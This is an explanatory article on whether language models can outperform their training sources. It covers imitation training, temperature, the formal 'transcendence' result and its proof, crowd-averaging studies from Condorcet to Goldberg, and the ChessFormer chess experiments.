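# Can AI models exceed the quality of their training data, and how is their best performance measured?

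## What it means for a model to exceed its training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from examples, most of them written by people, and spends the longest part of its training imitating them. The same method can produce a chess-playing program from records of human games. Because these models learn by imitation, many people conclude that they can at best be about as good as the ordinary author or player behind their data. Whether that is true depends on what exactly a model imitates and on what "better than its data" means, which can be at least four different things.

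### Imitation training

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model's learned probability distribution for that opening is 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

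Training compares the distribution with the token that came next in the data. It measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next token was "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it was "that". Training averages these losses over many tokens and adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower the average. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token.

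A model achieves a low loss by matching the frequencies in its training data. Suppose a phrase occurs a thousand times, followed by one word 700 times and by another 300 times. The model gets the lowest average loss by assigning these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it put nearly all the probability on the more common word, it would have a high loss on the other 300 cases. The learned distribution therefore reflects many writers, including their disagreements. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point in arguing against thinking of a model as a person, since its training target is a group of people, each with their own abilities and biases.

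A model's training sources are the people and systems whose outputs make up its training data. They include systems because developers now add text that other models wrote. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists such synthetic data among the training material of Claude Opus 5.5, the company's leading model in September 2026. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text.

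Chess is a cleaner case, and researchers on this question have relied on it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on human games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters in standard chess notation, and the model's only task was to predict the next character. The training data included the moves and the final result, but not the rules, a picture of the board, the players' ratings or a judgement on any move.

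### Sampling and temperature

The model produces text by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the learned probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text and draws again. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Before it has probabilities, the model computes a raw number for each token, a logit. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature, written τ, divides every logit before that step:

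probability of token i = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its learned probabilities. Lower values widen the gaps between logits, so likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and near 0 the model almost always takes the likeliest token. Values above 1 flatten the distribution. For the four-word example, Jurafsky and Martin give these probabilities:

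| Next word | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

If the program always picks the most likely token, ordinary prose becomes generic and repetitive. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it picks some odd tokens. Each is unlikely, but there are so many possible ones that together they spoil a fair number of sentences. Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library that relays requests to many companies' models, OpenAI rejects requests to its flagship GPT-6 Astra that specify one.

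Temperature changes how much more likely one word is than another, but not the order of the words, which is the same in every column of the table. No setting makes "that" more likely than "all". Changing the temperature can therefore improve the output only where the likelier option is also the better one.

### The later stages of training

A model that has had only this first training on a large body of data is called a base model. Developers then usually train it further in three ways. They fine-tune it on example requests paired with good responses, which is still imitation and still uses cross-entropy. In preference training, they show it pairs of responses, one marked as better, and shift probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, even if similar answers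 were rare in the data.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then on long documents. They followed this with fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The stages overlap somewhat, because the developers deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the base model's data.

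The objective itself changes sharply, though. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later training stages of an earlier and smaller Olmo model, lists the objective for each stage: cross-entropy through the end of fine-tuning, then a comparison between preferred and rejected responses, and finally ten times the score from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output is correct.

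Zhang and colleagues leave the later stages of training out of their analysis and assume that a model's knowledge and abilities already come from imitation. This makes the question clearer, because a model that learns from scores on its own answers gains information that was not in the text, so it is no surprise if the model departs from its sources.

### Likelihood and score

Likelihood and score are easy to confuse. Likelihood is how probable an output is, given the data. A score is a number that measures how well the output does a task, such as whether a proof holds, whether a program passes its tests, or how much a move improves the chance of winning. Papers on reinforcement learning usually call the score "reward".

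The likeliest continuation of a text is often the correct one. For example, most people who write "the square root of 4 is" go on to write "2". But a popular misconception can be a likely continuation even though it is wrong, and a new proof may be correct even though it is an unlikely one, since no one has written it down. Jurafsky and Martin note that the usual language-model training can enforce predictability but not truth.

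Evaluators measure prediction and task performance separately because a model can be good at the first and bad at the second. For example, a model could play chess like a beginner because it predicts beginners' games almost perfectly, including their blunders. Perplexity, which measures prediction, is the inverse of the probability that a model assigns to a text it has not seen, adjusted for length. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.44 would have a perplexity of about 2.3. Task performance can be measured by accuracy on an exam, such as the well-known MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

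### Four things a model might exceed

If three sources in a model's training data score 30, 30 and 90 on the same 100-question exam, their median score is 30 and their mean is 50. A model that copies each source equally often will also average 50, which is 20 points above the median source and 40 points below the best one.

The gap between median and mean comes entirely from the one strong source, and in other cases the median is the higher of the two. With scores of 30, 90 and 90, the mean is 70 and the median is 90, so the same kind of copying would leave the model below the median. Anyone who claims that imitation produces "average" quality therefore needs to specify which average they mean and whose writing it covers. Developers filter web text for quality, and Ettinger and colleagues adjusted how much of each kind of text they used partly based on its quality. The median passage in such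 a collection is probably better than the median passage on the web, and few people's everyday writing is included.

Beating the best single source is much harder, because the model must average more than 90. Most people seem to mean this comparison when they ask whether a model can exceed its training data.

A model can also be judged against the best source on each question. Suppose that the strong source misses ten questions on a 100-question test, and that the weak sources between them get six of those right. Someone who knew which source to trust on every question could score 96 using only the answers the sources had already given. Abreu and colleagues compare this to a group that lets its cryptographer handle the cryptography and its lawyer handle the international law.

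The last standard is the sources' combined knowledge. Suppose that two of the four questions none of the three sources answered each need one fact that only the strong source knows and another that only a weak source knows. Anyone who combined the facts would score 98, with two answers that no source gave. In the example from Abreu and colleagues, a cryptographer and a lawyer work out together whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal. To exceed this standard, a model would need something that does not follow from its sources' combined knowledge, such as the result of a new experiment.

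These comparisons depend heavily on the breadth of the test. On an exam that is half cryptography and half law, a cryptographer and a lawyer might each score 90 on their own half and 20 on the other, for an average of 55. A model that scores 80 on both halves would beat the best single source by 25 points, but the cryptographer would still be the better person to ask about cryptography. Chatbots benefit greatly from this effect because their training text covers more fields than almost any person is competent in.

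### The formal definition of transcendence

Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for a model that beats its best single source, and they define it as follows. There are k sources, f₁ to fₖ, which the paper calls experts. Each source is a rule that gives, for any input x, a probability distribution over outputs y; in chess, x is the game so far and y is the next move. A function r(x, y) gives the score of output y on input x. For any source or model f, let R(f) be its expected score: the average of r(x, y) when x comes from a chosen test distribution and y comes from f. If f̂ is the trained model, then transcendence means

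R(f̂) > max { R(f₁), R(f₂), …, R(fₖ) }

This comparison averages each source's scores over the whole test and then takes the highest average, which is 90 in the exam example. Picking the best source on each question before averaging is a different one of the four comparisons, and it gives 96. A model that scored 93 would transcend its sources, but on some questions it would still score below at least one of them.

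Whether a model meets the definition also depends on the sources in its data. *Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, puts the average player at about 1,500 on the rating scale it uses. A model that learned only from players rated 1,000 or less would transcend them by playing at 1,200, but it would still lose to most people on the site. The result also depends on the test distribution, since the same model may transcend its sources in openings but not in endgames.

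For their theory, Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any distribution, and sources who all face the same inputs and contribute equally. The trained model then equals the plain average of its sources, and they use this to prove that it cannot beat the best source at a temperature of 1. Abreu and colleagues keep the definition of transcendence but let the sources write about different things, as lawyers and cryptographers do. On each input, the model then gives the most weight to the sources who write about it most often.

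### A model's average and its best

R is an average, and a model's outputs vary around it. Two models can both average 50 on the exam but have very different best scores. Suppose one model picks a source at random at the start of each attempt and answers the whole exam as that source would. It scores 90 on a third of its attempts and 30 on the rest, so it has a 98% chance of scoring 90 at least once in ten attempts. The other model picks a new source at random for every question. Its total scores cluster around 50, and it would almost never reach 70 in ten attempts.

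Peak capability is the best a model can produce with a stated number of attempts, budget and method of selection. The method of selection matters because one good paper in a pile of ten is of little use unless someone can identify it. Evaluators measure peak capability with metrics such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Transcendence concerns only average performance, so a model can fail to meet the definition even when its best outputs are better than anything its sources usually produce. A source's performance also varies, and a player rated 1,000 sometimes plays a brilliant game, so a fair comparison sets the model's best of ten against that player's best of ten.

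## The argument that imitation limits a model to typical quality

The argument that imitation cannot lift a model above its sources has four premises:

1. Training rewards a model only for matching the distribution of its data.
2. A model that matches this distribution perfectly reproduces the mixture of its sources.
3. The average score of a mixture is the average of its sources' scores.
4. An average is never higher than the highest number in it.

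The model therefore cannot do better than its best source, and it does worse than that source unless all the sources are equally good.

Critics and researchers have made this claim in stronger and weaker forms. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) applied it to fiction in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. He pointed out that a program writing a story has to make thousands of choices that its user left open. If it averages the choices of other writers, he wrote, the result is "equivalent to the least interesting choices possible". He expected a program that mimics one particular writer to produce derivative work.

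Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, made a narrower claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accepted that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but argued that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important fields. They reasoned that new theorems and technologies lie beyond current human understanding, so existing human data cannot contain them.

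A version of the claim is also standard among researchers who train robots and other agents from demonstrations. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of that field, states that "by design, the agent is not in general intended to outperform the expert". This describes the purpose of the methods but doesn't prove a limit. The survey also covers exceptions, such as methods that infer the goal behind an expert's behaviour and train the agent to pursue it directly, sometimes with better results than the expert's.

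Chiang's version of the argument goes further than the premises allow. A model that matches its data averages the probabilities of its sources' choices, not the choices themselves. Suppose half of all writers would open a certain story with a wedding and half with a funeral. The model would then use each opening half the time, rather than write a compromise between the two. The blandness that Chiang noticed is real, but a program can also become bland by always choosing the most likely word, in which case it no longer matches the data.

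### The proof

Zhang and colleagues prove the claim as Proposition 1 of their paper. As before, f₁ to fₖ are the sources, r(x, y) is the score of output y on input x, and R(f) is the expected score of f over the test. The mixture of the sources, f̄, is the plain average of their probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

The first step is to show that the trained model f̂ equals this mixture. On any input, the average loss of a model f is the cross-entropy between f̄ and f, which splits into two parts:

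H(f̄, f) = H(f̄) + KL(f̄ ‖ f)

H(f̄) is the entropy of the mixture, a measure of how unpredictable the sources are. No model can reduce it. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss a model has because its probabilities are wrong. It is never negative, and it is zero only when f and f̄ are the same, so the model with the lowest possible loss is f̄.

The next step is to work out this model's expected score on a single input, written rₓ. This is the score of each output times its probability, added up over all outputs:

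rₓ(f̂) = Σ_y r(x, y) f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ rₓ(fᵢ)

The second equality holds because the score is linear in the probabilities, so the averaging can move outside the sum. For example, if three sources answer an exam question correctly with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the model answers it correctly with probability 0.5.

Averaging over all the inputs in the test then gives the result:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ max { R(f₁), …, R(fₖ) }

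The proof holds for any task and any scoring method. It sets a ceiling on the model's average score and also gives the exact value, which is the mean of its sources' scores. More data and a larger model can only bring the score closer to that mean.

The proof does need several assumptions:

- Every source is equally likely to supply the output on every input.
- The data is unlimited and the model can represent any distribution, so f̂ equals f̄ exactly.
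- Every input in the test has some chance of appearing in training.
- The model samples at a temperature of 1, and nobody selects among its outputs.
- No later training changes the model.

Abreu and colleagues ran an experiment under nearly these conditions. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. All the experts were equally likely to write about any topic. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs by these experts and tested how many facts it could complete. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each expert knew, as the proposition predicts. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues also fit the proposition, since they beat the highest rating in their data only at low temperatures.

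### Where the premises fail

The proof is valid, so anyone who thinks a model can outperform its best source has to reject one of the proof's assumptions. Each assumption is false for some real models, though that doesn't always make the model better.

Only a base model is trained solely to match its data, since reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize a score instead. Some human limits remain, because the score often comes from people. Silver and Sutton argue that if an expert judges an answer before anyone has tried it, the model can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer to score a model on the results of its answers, for example by rating an AI language tutor on its students' exam results.

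A model also cannot match the mixture perfectly, because real data is too sparse. In the Lichess games that Zhang and colleagues used, most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur only once, so the data contains one human move for each and no distribution of moves to copy. The model has to generalise from similar positions, which can make it worse than its sources if it misses a detail that a strong player would have seen. Generalising can also make it better, for instance if it learns a simple rule that fits the games but leaves out individual players' slips, or if it combines facts that never appeared together in any one source.

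Users and developers often sample at a temperature below 1. A low temperature makes the model more likely to output the option with the most support among its sources, which works like a majority vote and can cancel out individual errors.

Equal weighting is probably the least realistic assumption for ordinary text, since people write most about what they know, and Zhang and colleagues note that their result may not hold with unequal weights. Even within a single document, the opening sentences reveal a good deal about the writer. A weaker limit still applies at a temperature of 1, because a weighted average on a given question can't exceed the best source's score on that question, however unequal the weights are. In the earlier exam example, the limit rises from 90 to 96.

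Neither voting nor better weighting can correct an error that all the sources share. Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent that learned from the thoughts and expert answers of people 5,000 years ago, and that might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will need to do the same. This seems right to me about the limits of voting, but it's a much weaker claim than that models are stuck at typical quality, since most mistakes in human writing are ones that somebody else has avoided.

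### What the limit leaves open

Even if every assumption holds, the proposition limits only the average score. The earlier exam-taking model that followed one of its three sources throughout each attempt had a 98% chance of matching the best one at least once in ten attempts. In general, if the best source accounts for a share w of the outputs, the probability of seeing its work at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ, which for that model gives

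1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.983

The probability falls quickly as the best source becomes rarer. If that source supplies one output in a thousand, ten attempts have about a 1% chance of including its work, and returning to 98% requires about 3,900 attempts.

The result also depends on whether the model keeps to one source. Suppose a proof has ten steps, only the best source gets any of them right, and the model picks a source again at each step. Its average score per step is the same as before, but the probability that all ten steps are right is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. Reaching a 98% chance of one complete proof would take about 231,000 attempts. A well-trained language model should usually come closer to keeping to one source, because the beginning of an answer is evidence about what kind of author would continue it.

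### Typical text and middling text

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that a language model's long outputs almost always belong to a "typical set", which is a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical texts. "Typical" here is a technical term from information theory and does not mean "of middling quality". If it did, the result would come close to proving that models write middling text. The technical meaning is easiest to see with a coin.

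Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody would see it in practice. Nearly every run has around 900 heads and 100 tails. These are the typical runs. Each is far less likely than all heads, but there are so many of them that together they account for almost all the probability.

For a language model, the equivalent of counting heads is to measure how surprising each token was. The surprise of a token is its cross-entropy loss, measured with base-2 logarithms. Before each draw, the model's probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect on average, which is the entropy of that draw. For a text with tokens y₁ to y_N, let pₙ be the distribution from which the model drew the nth token. The theorem compares two averages:

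- the actual surprise per token, l = −(1/N) Σₙ log₂ pₙ(yₙ)
- the expected surprise per token, h = (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ)

As the text gets longer, the probability that l and h differ by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. The typical set consists of the texts for which l and h are close. The theorem holds even though each token depends on all the earlier ones, whereas the simplest version of this law requires independent draws, such as coin tosses.

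None of these quantities involves a score. A text is typical for a model if it is about as surprising as the model's probabilities imply, whether or not it is good. Typical texts are a small share of possible texts, but this isn't evidence that they are poor, since good texts are also a tiny fraction of grammatical ones. If a model's entropy averages 1 bit per token, there are still roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ typical texts of 1,000 tokens, which can include many good and bad ones.

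Mudireddy and colleagues checked the theorem on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The models' own outputs stayed within two standard deviations of the expected surprise, as the theorem predicts. Some of the very long outputs counted as typical even though they were ungrammatical and repetitive. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text from ChatGPT's o1 Pro model were both several standard deviations too surprising to count as typical for Llama. Excerpts from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were not surprising enough to count as typical, because Llama had memorised them.

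These are only a handful of texts and two fairly weak models, but they are enough to show that typicality and quality are different. Poor text was typical, while well-regarded prose was sometimes too probable to be typical and sometimes too improbable. The theorem does imply that ordinary sampling will almost never produce a long text far outside the typical set, however good it is. Llama would almost never reproduce even the memorised excerpts word for word by random sampling, because with a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would probably go wrong within about 100 tokens. But the typical set depends on the model, prompt and sampling method, so a different prompt gives a different set of texts, which may be much better.

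### Predicting people and being one of them

Yudkowsky (2023), a prominent writer on the risks of AI, gave another reply in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argued that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. His example was a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy. A model that reads the list from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which for large primes is beyond any known practical method on ordinary computers.

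Other kinds of text have the same asymmetry to a lesser degree. A scientist writing the results section of a paper already knows how the experiment turned out. An essay may take days to revise, while a model has to predict each word with a fixed and fairly small amount of computation. Records of games between chess engines are a clearer example, because a model would have to play at the engines' level to predict them perfectly.

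In the proposition, each source is a rule that turns an input into an output. On the list of primes, the source scores perfectly because it gives the right factors every time, even though the same person would fail if given only the product. A model that equalled its source on this task would be better at factoring than any human. So if a model can only be as good as its sources, its limit is the quality of the written record, which can include things people could not have produced from the preceding words alone.

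The reply works best against the idea that training stops rewarding improvement once a model is as intelligent as the people it learns from, because there is always some text that a more capable model would predict better. But an actual model may not become that capable. Yudkowsky himself said that GPT would not manage to factor large numbers, and readers who replied to his essay distinguished between what the training objective rewards and what a particular system, with its limited size and computation, can learn. Some accepted his conclusion about the objective but rejected his claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human", since people don't perform perfectly at the tasks they face either. One reviewer added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had stopped training models only to predict human text.

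The reply also establishes little about the quality of what a model writes. People make errors, and models are, in Yudkowsky's words, "being trained to *predict* human error". He compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, mistakes included. Her mistakes on stage may not show that she would make them herself, but the audience still sees them. At a temperature of 1, a model that fully understood a chess position and knew which blunder a weak player would make there would play the blunder as often as the weak player does. Another model might understand nothing about the position and have learned only how often such players blunder. If both match the data perfectly, they produce the same moves and get the same average score, and Proposition 1 applies equally to both. Their play would differ only if someone changed the conditions, for example by giving them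 a context that calls for a stronger player or by training them to win.

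## How averaging removes the errors of individual sources

At temperatures below 1, where Proposition 1 no longer applies, a model can beat its best source because mistakes that only a few sources make disappear from its answers. Mathematicians and psychologists studied this effect in people long before language models existed, and their results help predict when it fails.

### Juries and crowds

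The French mathematician Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. Suppose a jury chooses between two verdicts, each juror has the same probability p of being right, and the jurors' errors are independent, so that one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a majority vote is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, a jury of 3 is right 65% of the time, a jury of 11 about 75%, and a jury of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single juror. With p = 0.4, a jury of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

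Francis Galton, an English statistician, found a similar effect for numerical estimates. In a competition, 787 people guessed how much an ox would weigh after being slaughtered and dressed. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the median guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the true weight of 1,198. He treated the median as the result of a vote, because a majority of the entrants would have called any other figure too low or too high.

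Most individual guesses were much further off. In the table of guesses that *Statistical Investigations* reprints, the lowest quarter were at or below 1,162 pounds and the highest quarter at or above 1,236, so about half of the entrants missed by at least 36 pounds. Still, roughly a tenth of the guesses, those between 1,188 and 1,207 pounds, were about as close as the median or closer. Some of these entrants were probably lucky. The definition of transcendence largely removes the effect of luck by averaging each source's scores over many inputs.

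Galton compared the entrants to ordinary voters. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most of them were probably butchers, farmers and others whose work required them to estimate the meat on a living animal. He based this on similar competitions in Cornwall, not on a list of the entrants. If he was right, the ox competition is an example of competent people pooling their judgement, a case where Condorcet's theorem also predicts a benefit.

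### Models of a single judge

Averaging can also remove the errors that one person makes from case to case. In the 1960s, psychologists began to find that a simple formula fitted to an expert's judgements could be more accurate than the expert. They called this bootstrapping. It resembles training a language model because the formula is fitted only to the judgements, not to the right answers.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only 11 personality-test scores for each patient and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, with the weights that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He then compared both the ratings and the formulas' predictions with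 the patients' actual diagnoses.

| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 ratings for each patient | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

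He explained this with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy of the judge = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the model = G·Rₑ

G is the correlation between the judge's formula and the best formula for the diagnoses. Rₑ measures how well the best formula predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well the judge's formula predicts the judge's ratings. C measures any useful insight in the ratings that a linear formula misses. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The accuracy of the judge's formula was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's departures from the formula reduced this to 0.24, and the extra insight added back about 0.05, for a total of about 0.29. The formula is more accurate than the judge when removing the noise in the ratings raises accuracy by more than losing the insight lowers it.

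The average of all 29 ratings was better than the typical psychologist and the typical model, but worse than the best psychologist. Averaging therefore does not guarantee transcendence, since one source may be too far ahead of the others. Averaging was still useful, because Goldberg could find no reliable way to identify the best judge without knowing the diagnoses.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described similar results from his 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, while the correlation for a linear model of the committee was 0.25. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so the study is weak evidence by itself. Dawes also discussed a study in which bank loan officers predicted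 which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of the officers were right 72% of the time. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios to suit a linear formula better, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

A more serious problem is that the experts may have contributed less to these formulas than the word "bootstrapping" suggests. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already reported that linear models could beat real judges even when their weights were random apart from having the right sign. Such models averaged 0.30 on Goldberg's patients, almost the same as the models of the psychologists, and 0.39 in the Oregon study, well above the model of the committee. Much of the improvement seems to come from applying sensible variables consistently, rather than from capturing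 how an expert weighs them.

In both cases, though, the formula gives a single central prediction. If it instead drew a rating at random from the range the psychologist might have given, the inconsistency would return. A language model at a temperature of 1 draws at random in this way, and lowering the temperature makes it behave more like the formula.

### Low temperature as a vote

For a given chess position, an ideal model learns what share of players would make each move. Always choosing the most likely move is therefore equivalent to taking a vote among the players. Researchers call this a majority vote, but the winning move only needs more votes than any other move. This helps a lot when the players' mistakes are spread across many different moves.

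Suppose that 40% of players would find the right move in a position, and six wrong moves get 10% each. At a temperature of 1 the model is right 40% of the time. Dividing the logits by τ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this squares the probabilities, so the right move gets

0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 0.73

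If the model always takes the top choice, it is always right, even though most players would be wrong.

Now suppose that 40% still find the right move, but 45% make the same tempting blunder and three other moves get 5% each. The probability of a right move is then very different at low temperatures:

| Errors in the position | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 | Top choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
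| Scattered over six moves | 40% | 73% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Mostly one shared blunder | 40% | 43% | 38% | 24% | 0% |

Taking the top choice gains 60 percentage points in the first kind of position and loses 40 in the second. On a mixture of the two, it gives a net gain if fewer than 60% of the positions have the shared blunder.

Zhang and colleagues state the general condition as Proposition 2. The model that always takes the likeliest output, f̂_max, beats the best source if and only if there is some temperature below 1 such that the original model beats the best source at that temperature and at every lower one. As the temperature falls towards 0, probability concentrates on the top option, so the original model's expected score approaches that of f̂_max. If the score of f̂_max is strictly above the best source's, the original model's score must also be above it at every low enough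 temperature greater than 0.

Proposition 3 applies this to a single source that knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. With probability ρ it chooses any of the possible outputs, and otherwise it chooses correctly:

f_ρ(y|x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) f*(y|x)

|Y| is the number of possible outputs, and f* is a source that is always right. Random choice adds the same amount to every option, so the right one stays on top as long as ρ is below 1. With 30 possible moves and ρ = 0.99, the source plays the right move 4.3% of the time and each wrong move 3.3% of the time, yet a model that takes the top choice plays perfectly. The proposition assumes unlimited data. In practice, it would probably take several thousand examples of the same position to tell 4.3% from 3.3% reliably.

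The paper's formula for temperature unusually applies softmax to the probabilities themselves. The standard method applies it to logits, which differ from the logarithms of the probabilities only by a constant. In the example with six scattered errors, the paper's formula gives the right move a probability of only 0.23 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 1, it gives 0.18, while the standard method gives 0.40. The propositions still hold because both formulas put all the probability on the top option as the temperature approaches 0. The experiments appear to use the standard method, since the paper describes a temperature of 1 as the original distribution.

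A real model also applies the vote to each token rather than to the whole answer. In the chess model, each token is a single character. Suppose 40% of players would play the pawn move "e4", and 20% would play each of three knight moves, which all begin with "N". A model that picks the most likely character at each step starts with "N" and ends up with a move that has half the support of "e4". The same can happen in ordinary text, where one answer can begin in many ways. Abreu and colleagues cite work in which a majority vote over a model's complete outputs improves its performance.

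### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with their ChessFormer chess models, which have 50 million parameters (weights) and are tiny by current standards. They trained three models on games from a Lichess database of about one billion games played between January and October 2023. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and the third on games by players rated up to 1,500.

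The models were rated on 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine that can also play at reduced strength. Earlier games against programs that imitate human players on Lichess had given these levels ratings of about 1,550, 1,840 and 2,140. ChessFormer lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, though another passage in the paper gives about 1,450 for the model with the 1,000 limit. Under the usual rating formula, even a model rated 1,450 would score about 93% against a player rated 1,000, who would be among the strongest in that model's training data. The model with a limit of 1,500 did not exceed its limit.

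The researchers then looked at where the improvement came from. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at the lowest temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Stockfish's best move | One of its best three | One of its best five |
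| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the average gain of about two percentage points per move came from relatively large gains in a few positions, some above five points, rather than a small gain everywhere. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly make reasonable moves but lose through occasional blunders. These games averaged about 38 moves. A player who makes a serious mistake on 5% of moves gets through 38 moves without one only 14% of the time, compared with 68% for a player who makes one on 1% of moves.

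The failure of the third model is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a noisy version of one rated 1,500, but that a player rated 1,500 does not play like a noisy version of one rated 2,000. If so, the stronger players' games would contain less noise for voting to remove. To test this, they measured the entropy of human moves in roughly 3,000 common positions for each rating limit. The moves were on average less varied in the data with higher limits, as the explanation predicts.

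This is fairly weak evidence. The measurement covers only positions that recur more than 100 times, so it leaves out most of the middle of the game. Entropy falls when players agree on good moves as well as when they share bad ones. The experiment also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that 1,500 is about the best such a small model can achieve when it has to follow the game from written moves without seeing the board. Training a much larger model on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

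Zhang and colleagues also ran an artificial experiment where the model's size was not an issue. Five simulated experts sorted random inputs into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. A linear model learned from 10,000 examples, each labeled by a randomly chosen expert. The model beat the best expert when the temperature was low and the experts' rules differed enough.

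They also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors in language too, but it does not establish that the models beat their best source, because nobody knows how well the people who wrote the training text would have answered the questions.

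### Facts that most sources get wrong

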